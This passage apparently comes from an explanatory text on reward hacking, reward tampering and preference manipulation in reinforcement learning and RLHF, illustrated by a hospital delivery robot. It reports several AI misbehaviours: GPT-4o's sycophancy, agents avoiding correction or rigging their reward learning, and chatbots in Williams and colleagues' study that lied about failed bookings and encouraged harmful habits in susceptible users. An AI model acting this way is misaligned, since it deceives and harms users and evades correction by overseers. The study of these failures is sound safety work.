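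- **Endings.** Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- **Uneven rates.** Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, get a different share of positive reactions from others, such as requests for images. A model can predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
- **Earlier turns.** The models relied too much on how happy the user had already seemed, and too little on the latest reply.

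Nie and colleagues therefore kept these signals out of reinforcement learning. They used two of them, thumbs-ups and continued conversations, only to help choose good responses for the model to imitate.

They also found that the reward model isn't always the cause of unwanted behaviour. When they removed all emojis from the responses before scoring them, the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of the earlier conversation in its prompts, so the team now cleans the prompts as well.

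### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is a likely cause but may not be the only one.

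Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the update because the users had reacted well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

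The trial users' approval was weak evidence, because the update had trained the model on the same kind of approval. A model will tend to do well on a test of what it has just been trained to optimise. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### Staying close to the starting policy

The usual way to limit optimisation is a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, as in DPO. Gao and colleagues found, however, that the penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence in their experiments. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

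Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose it overrates some behaviour by $t$ points, and the starting policy shows that behaviour with a tiny probability $q$. If the trained policy shows it with probability $a$ instead, its average proxy score rises by about $at$, while the KL divergence is only about

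$$a \log\frac{a}{q}.$$

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, where $q = 1/t^2$, with a light-tailed one, where $q = e^{-t}$.

| Size of the error ($t$) | How often the trained policy exploits it ($a$) | Gain in proxy score | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.00016 | 10 |

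If the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, the policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while staying almost identical to the starting policy and bringing no benefit to the people it serves. With light-tailed errors, the same proxy gain requires a divergence of about 10 from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes the true reward grow without limit.

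Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best result was a very poor exploit, because a policy that used it in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.02 points at a divergence of about 13. The independence assumption is less realistic, as they acknowledge. A designer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, which takes one line of code.

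A KL penalty can also hold back an agent that needs to change. Suppose the hospital's robot trained at night and takes route B on 99% of trips. The corridor then fills up, and the hospital gives the robot a correct reward under which route A is better by 3 points. With a KL penalty measured from the night-time policy, the best odds of taking A are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\, e^{3/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the robot takes route A on only 17% of trips, even though its reward is correct. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it takes route A on 80%. After an environment change, the hospital should therefore check the reward in the new conditions, then either lower $\lambda$ or measure the penalty relative to a policy that already suits those conditions.

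### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping would be ideal if the designer could see the true score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends watching for signs of over-optimisation and stopping training before performance collapses. It also points out that optimising less doesn't fix an unreliable reward. For example, a robot whose reward ignores close passes will learn something wrong no matter how early training stops.

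The stopping point needn't be exact. In the invented example $d(1 - 0.25d)$, the gold score is within about 6% of its peak anywhere between $d = 1.5$ and $d = 2.5$, so stopping somewhat early loses little. By $d = 4$, the gold score has fallen to zero.

The hospital could save a copy of the robot's policy at regular intervals and ask staff to compare deliveries by the newest copy with deliveries by the one before. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the comparison would catch a clear decline but miss a slight one. Cheaper signs can fill the gaps between these checks:

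- The proxy score keeps rising while people's preference for the new policy has levelled off.
- The reward model prefers the new policy far more often than it did in earlier successful updates.
- Scores diverge between two sources of test cases, such as old and new wards.
- A simple count, such as trip length or the number of stops, moves sharply for no good reason.

None of these signs would be reliable alone. The proxy score also rises when the agent makes real progress, and a count can change because the agent has found a better way to work.

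### Combining several reward models

Training on several reward models can help because an exploit that works on one may not work on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supported this with experiments that used a gold reward model in place of people. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human comparisons instead and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't prevent several exploits.

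The difference between independent and shared errors explains much of this. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if $n$ reward models have no bias in common, the shortfall in true reward from training on their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many models halves it. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the best one under the biased reward. For example, ten reward models fitted to clips from empty corridors will all fail to penalise close passes.

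*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which a language model trained on mathematics problems earned its reward from the judgements of several evaluator models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators accepted.

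In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models from successive rounds did little better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging improved substantially, as did training on the lowest of the models' scores. Both came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons. Pooling needs only one reward model during training, so it is the better method to try first. An ensemble makes more sense when its members learned from different people or conditions.

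### Combining different goals

Designers can also reward several goals at once, as Meta did with helpfulness, safety and hearts. Adding the rewards with fixed weights lets the agent trade one goal for another at a constant rate. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a bad business plan. The main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model that predicts thumbs-ups gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If thumbs-ups have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has $1 - w$, the honest reply totals $1 - 0.7w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.2w$. The flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.44. A team that raised the weight gradually might see no problem until it passed that point.

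If the agent must not sacrifice a goal, setting a minimum standard for it is safer than giving it a weight. For example, if replies needed a main reward of at least 0.9, the flattering reply would be ruled out at any weight. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for their chatbot, which would optimise for hearts only while its helpfulness score stayed high. They haven't tested this rule, and it would still depend on the helpfulness model being right. Instead, they tried several weights and kept the moderate one. That limited the damage, but helpfulness still fell by 4%.

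### Keeping a reward model out of training

An agent can't directly learn to exploit a reward model that isn't used in its training. Nie and colleagues trained two kinds of model on their annotators' comparisons. One scores each response separately and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The other compares two responses and picks the better one. They used this second model only for evaluation, alongside the first. They say this helps limit reward hacking, but they report no test of how many exploits it caught, so there is little evidence that it works.

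Such a check can also lose its independence. If both models were trained on the same annotators' answers, they may share the annotators' mistakes. And if a team trains 50 policies and releases the one the held-out model scores highest, it is optimising against that model too, by best-of-50 sampling. The hospital should therefore train its held-out model on different annotators' answers about different clips, and use it to reject bad policies but not to choose which one to release.

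## Keeping the agent from steering the people it learns from

A held-out reward model still depends on people's answers, and the delivery robot works among the people who give them. Suppose that each morning the robot asks one member of staff what its penalty for a close pass should be, and uses the answer. The nurses would say 5 points and the porters would say 1. The robot's best trip scores −6 with a penalty of 5, by route A, and −5 with a penalty of 1, by route B. If it maximises its score under whatever penalty it ends up with, it will ask a porter every morning, and so choose its own reward even though everyone answers sincerely.

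### Learning a reward while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. A history $h$ is the full record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ after that history. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

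$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

A policy can raise this value by doing well under a given reward function or by producing a history that leaves the agent with an easier one.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor reward function pays 1. The paper distinguishes these kinds of learning process:

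- A **riggable** process lets the agent's policy change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over the possible histories.
- An **unriggable** process keeps that average the same for every policy, from any point in the history. In symbols, $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ doesn't depend on $\pi$.
- An **uninfluenceable** process takes the reward function from facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. If $\mu$ stands for a possible environment, then $P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$.

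Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The child's process can be of any kind, depending on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

| Child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
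| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the family, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. If their answers are separate coin flips, no such fact can exist, because in some families the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child would become certain of banker after asking the mother and of doctor after asking the father, so both would have to be right.

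In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and will even give up reward to do so. If asking the mother takes 1 point off either reward, the child still asks her, because that gives 9 as a banker, while asking the father gives 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father scores higher under both the banker reward (10 rather than 9) and the doctor reward (1 rather than 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. Any riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabeling of its reward functions.

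An agent can still steer an unriggable process. For example, a coin flip might decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with the agent earning a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards without swapping sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning against a competent opponent, so it will always swap.

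Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the equivalent process can use a reward that nobody would have chosen. In the coin-flip example, if both parents would say banker, their equivalent process gives the child 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

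### Asking what people would have said

Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent pursues the reward it would have learned under some fixed default policy. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then put in one of its own. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been there had the agent never been switched on, it can still change what is in the envelope, but doing so no longer changes the reward function it has to maximise.

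Formally, let $\pi_0$ be the default policy. In environment $\mu$, each reward function gets the probability

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The agent's real actions don't appear in this formula, except that they may help it work out which environment it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a 4-by-3 grid. The father stands one square from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so what she would say determines its reward. The researchers treated her answer as correct for both agents.

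| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin flips | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
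| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent harmlessly wastes time by walking over to hear an answer it could already predict. The second row shows a more serious failure, in which the agent avoids both parents because they would say doctor, and hearing this would leave it with a less rewarding career. This is a failure whichever parent is the better guide, but the score of 2.45 in the third row depends on which parent is better.

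A real agent would find the counterfactual much harder to calculate. It would have to predict what people would have said in a world that never happened, and its designers would have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms it can use. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The hospital modifies the robot's reward at every refit, so it needs a way to keep refitting without giving the robot a reason to interfere.

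### Letting people correct the reward

Feedback tampering occurs when an agent influences how people's feedback trains or updates its reward function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent has an incentive to do this, meaning that it can tamper and would get more reward if it did.

In their example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. On two other squares, the agent can flip the reward for rocks or the reward for diamonds by itself. Its best behaviour depends on how it scores its plans:

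| How the agent scores a plan | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function is in force at each later step | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| By today's reward function, expecting its later actions to follow later ones | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By today's reward function, as if its later actions would follow it too | Neither avoids the user nor changes the rewards, and ends up collecting diamonds |
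| By the reward the user intends, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row resists correction because it would stop collecting rocks if corrected. The agent in the third row ignores that consequence, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause a correction.

Suppose the hospital's robot plans in this third way, with the current penalty of 3.39. It then scores route B at −7.39 and route A at −6 on every future trip it considers. The chance that staff will later mind close passes less doesn't raise route B's score, so the robot has no reason to wear them down. But the hospital could bring the problem back by accident. If it tried ten policies for six months each and kept the one with the best staff ratings at the end, it might keep the one that had worn the staff down most, even though no robot had planned to wear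 them down.

The guarantee for agents in the third row also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. This requirement would not be met if, for example, other people could read the robot's reward function and that changed how much they cooperated with it.

An agent of the fourth kind can prepare for corrections before they come, which may make it more careful about side effects. But the designer has to specify how people's feedback relates to what they want, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. The agent also has an incentive to get more information, which could lead it to interrogate its user forcefully, in an example from Everitt and colleagues. Counterfactual agents can ignore real corrections too, if people wouldn't have made them under the default policy. The paper therefore suggests an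 agent that learns from feedback but doesn't resist changes to the learning process, so that people can switch to a simpler method if the learning goes wrong. This seems the most sensible of the designs it considers, because the designer doesn't have to get the model of human feedback right the first time.

### When the agent changes what people want

These remedies assume that there is one intended reward for the agent to find. If the robot has really changed how staff feel about close passes, their judgements from last year and today may both be sincere, and someone has to decide which ones count.

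In Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process, actions can change a person's cognitive state $\theta$. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can be applied to any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under $R_\theta$ for every $\theta$ the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He judges each action as follows:

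| Bob's state | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he later comes to like it. Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it. No policy is best by both standards, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises total approval, and Bob judges each step by the preferences he has at that step. Over $H$ steps, constant influence earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and doing nothing earns $10H$. Doing nothing is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence is better over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten steps, by 800 to 100. Over ten steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although his natural self would score those steps at −1,000.

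Having natural Bob object more strongly because the change will last doesn't settle the comparison. If he can raise his objection to outweigh his later enjoyment, the conspiracy theorist can raise his enjoyment in return, and so on without end. Adding up the two sets of numbers also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same rewards and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she's tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the other system to influence Bob. No formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can give both answers, so the designer also has to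 judge which influence is legitimate.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences does not always remove the incentive to change them. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again, against his current wishes. Relearning his preferences each month may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will keep asking for more of the same.

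A system that follows someone's initial preferences can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. An assistant that follows this ambition motivates him to become one and then keeps him one, even though he now hates it and would score each step at −10.

The paper compares eight objectives in all:

| Objective | How it judges a step | How it fails |
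|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person at that moment | Influences Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | By the person at the end | Influences Bob even in a single step, since he approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | By the person at the start | Locks in early preferences, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system | Can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
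| Constrained real-time reward | By the person at that moment, but only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway are allowed | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the person at that moment, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, and does worse on tasks that need planning |
| Privileged reward | By one version of the person that the designer considers right | The designer may choose wrongly, and pursuing that version's goals can still change the person |
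| Unambiguous desirability with Pareto efficiency | By every version the person could become, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often leaves only inaction, as with Bob and Diana |

Under the last objective, the system considers only policies that pass the test and picks one that no other policy could improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This objective is more flexible than a ban on influence because it permits influence if every version of the person welcomes it.

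Existing methods roughly match some of these objectives. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles real-time reward. Standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them. It also resembles myopic reward, because it usually optimizes for one response at a time.

Several of the objectives depend on knowing how people would have changed without the system. The hospital could estimate this by keeping robots out of one ward. Suppose the penalty for a close pass falls from 5 points to 1 where robots work, but only from 5 to 4 on the ward without them. If the wards are otherwise alike, the robots account for about 3 points of the 4-point drop. Route B scores −8 under the penalty of 4 expected without robots, so the robot should stay on route A. The comparison would be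 less reliable if staff moved between wards or talked about the robots with staff from the other ward.

### How far ahead the agent plans

Influencing people often lowers an agent's reward before raising it, so whether the agent does it depends on how many steps ahead it counts rewards. If wearing the hospital's staff down takes 50 close passes, the robot loses 3 points on each, or 150 in all, before it starts to gain 1 point per trip. It then needs another 150 trips to recover the loss, so a robot that maximises moment-by-moment approval would wear the staff down only if it planned more than 200 trips ahead.

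Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of problems, in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't go back after changing from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the system considers.

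But planning further ahead can also remove the incentive to recommend clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes users distrust later recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon might let the system learn that habit-forming content earns more reward over months, which would replace one kind of bad influence with another.

The incentive to influence the person can even appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Over 5 steps, influence earns 4 points and leaving the person alone earns 5. Influence earns more for every horizon from 6 to 15 steps, but over 16 steps it earns 15 points and leaving the person alone earns 16. A designer who tested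 only horizons of 5 and 20 steps would therefore miss the incentive. Changing the horizon is useful against a known kind of influence, but it can't guarantee safety against unknown kinds.

### Acceptable help without a correct objective

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can limit a system to giving help that every version of the person would welcome, which may leave it doing very little, or they can decide which influence is acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that any definitive notion of optimal behaviour exists when preferences change.

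The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because friends, teachers and therapists help people whose wishes change, and mostly do so acceptably, without a complete theory of how to serve a changing person. People also hold elections despite impossibility results about combining the preferences of different individuals.

In the hospital example, staff disagree about whether a close pass should lose 5 points or 1, but they all take off one point for a minute of delay, so their scores share a scale. Under either penalty, route A scores at most one point below route B, whereas route B can score three points below route A. The hospital can therefore choose route A without deciding which staff are right.

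However, the comparison with human helpers is persuasive only for agents whose optimisation has firm limits. Training does something close to trying thousands of approaches to find the one that wins the most approval, and a friend who helps acceptably doesn't do that.

### Chatbots that picked out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta with safety training, and used four simulated settings:

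| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
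| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't need paired answers, and then collected new conversations. The original model behaved well almost everywhere, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

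At first, all the simulated users gave high ratings to harmful replies. That is plausible for the booking setting, since nobody could see the tool's error, but less so for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a mix of users. Those whom the chatbot's notes described as gullible or dependent on its advice rewarded harmful encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else appropriately.

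An invented example shows why such a small share can be enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains 3 rating points with a susceptible user and loses 5 with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, harmful replies improve its ratings overall only when more than five in eight users are susceptible. But if it can identify the susceptible users and give harmful replies only to them, it gains 3 points with each and loses nothing with the rest, so the share of susceptible users hardly matters.

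The word "gullible" in the notes might have made this too easy, so the researchers ran follow-up tests with different clues, in which half the users were susceptible. When the notes differed only in whether a user's favourite colour was red or blue, the chatbot learned to use the colour to tell the two groups apart. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

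The usual defences worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful-looking conversations often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour is harder for a user or a filter to detect.

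Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. Adding the safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much less harmful. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those in training, since a general test may never include the kind of user the model has learned to exploit. Even if a few test cases did include such a user, the average score would hide the problem.

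Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot write private notes before replying, the notes nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though some also expressed a willingness to deceive. Training hadn't included such notes, so it changed the model's justifications without directly rewarding them. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

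In these experiments, agents exploited weaknesses that users already had. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, and use "tampering" only for deeper, more lasting changes to what people want. The simulated users' standards stayed fixed, so the results are not evidence that a chatbot can do to real people what the system in the example did to Bob. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, in which theory suggests influence should be more rewarding, but training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm.

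The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting users who took the harmful step always had a good experience afterwards, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues reply that in real training, only a small minority of users would need to reward harmful replies for the effect to appear. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, trained partly on thumbs-up reactions, also became more flattering to real users. The effect is therefore credible, but the 2% figure doesn't measure how many real users are susceptible.

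Paid annotators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. The hospital can get the same protection by having staff from the ward without robots judge recorded trips, and by withholding their identities from the robot. The robot can't have worn these judges down, but they also don't know what it is like to have one brush past them every day. The hospital should therefore keep asking the staff who do, and investigate if the two groups' answers start to diverge.
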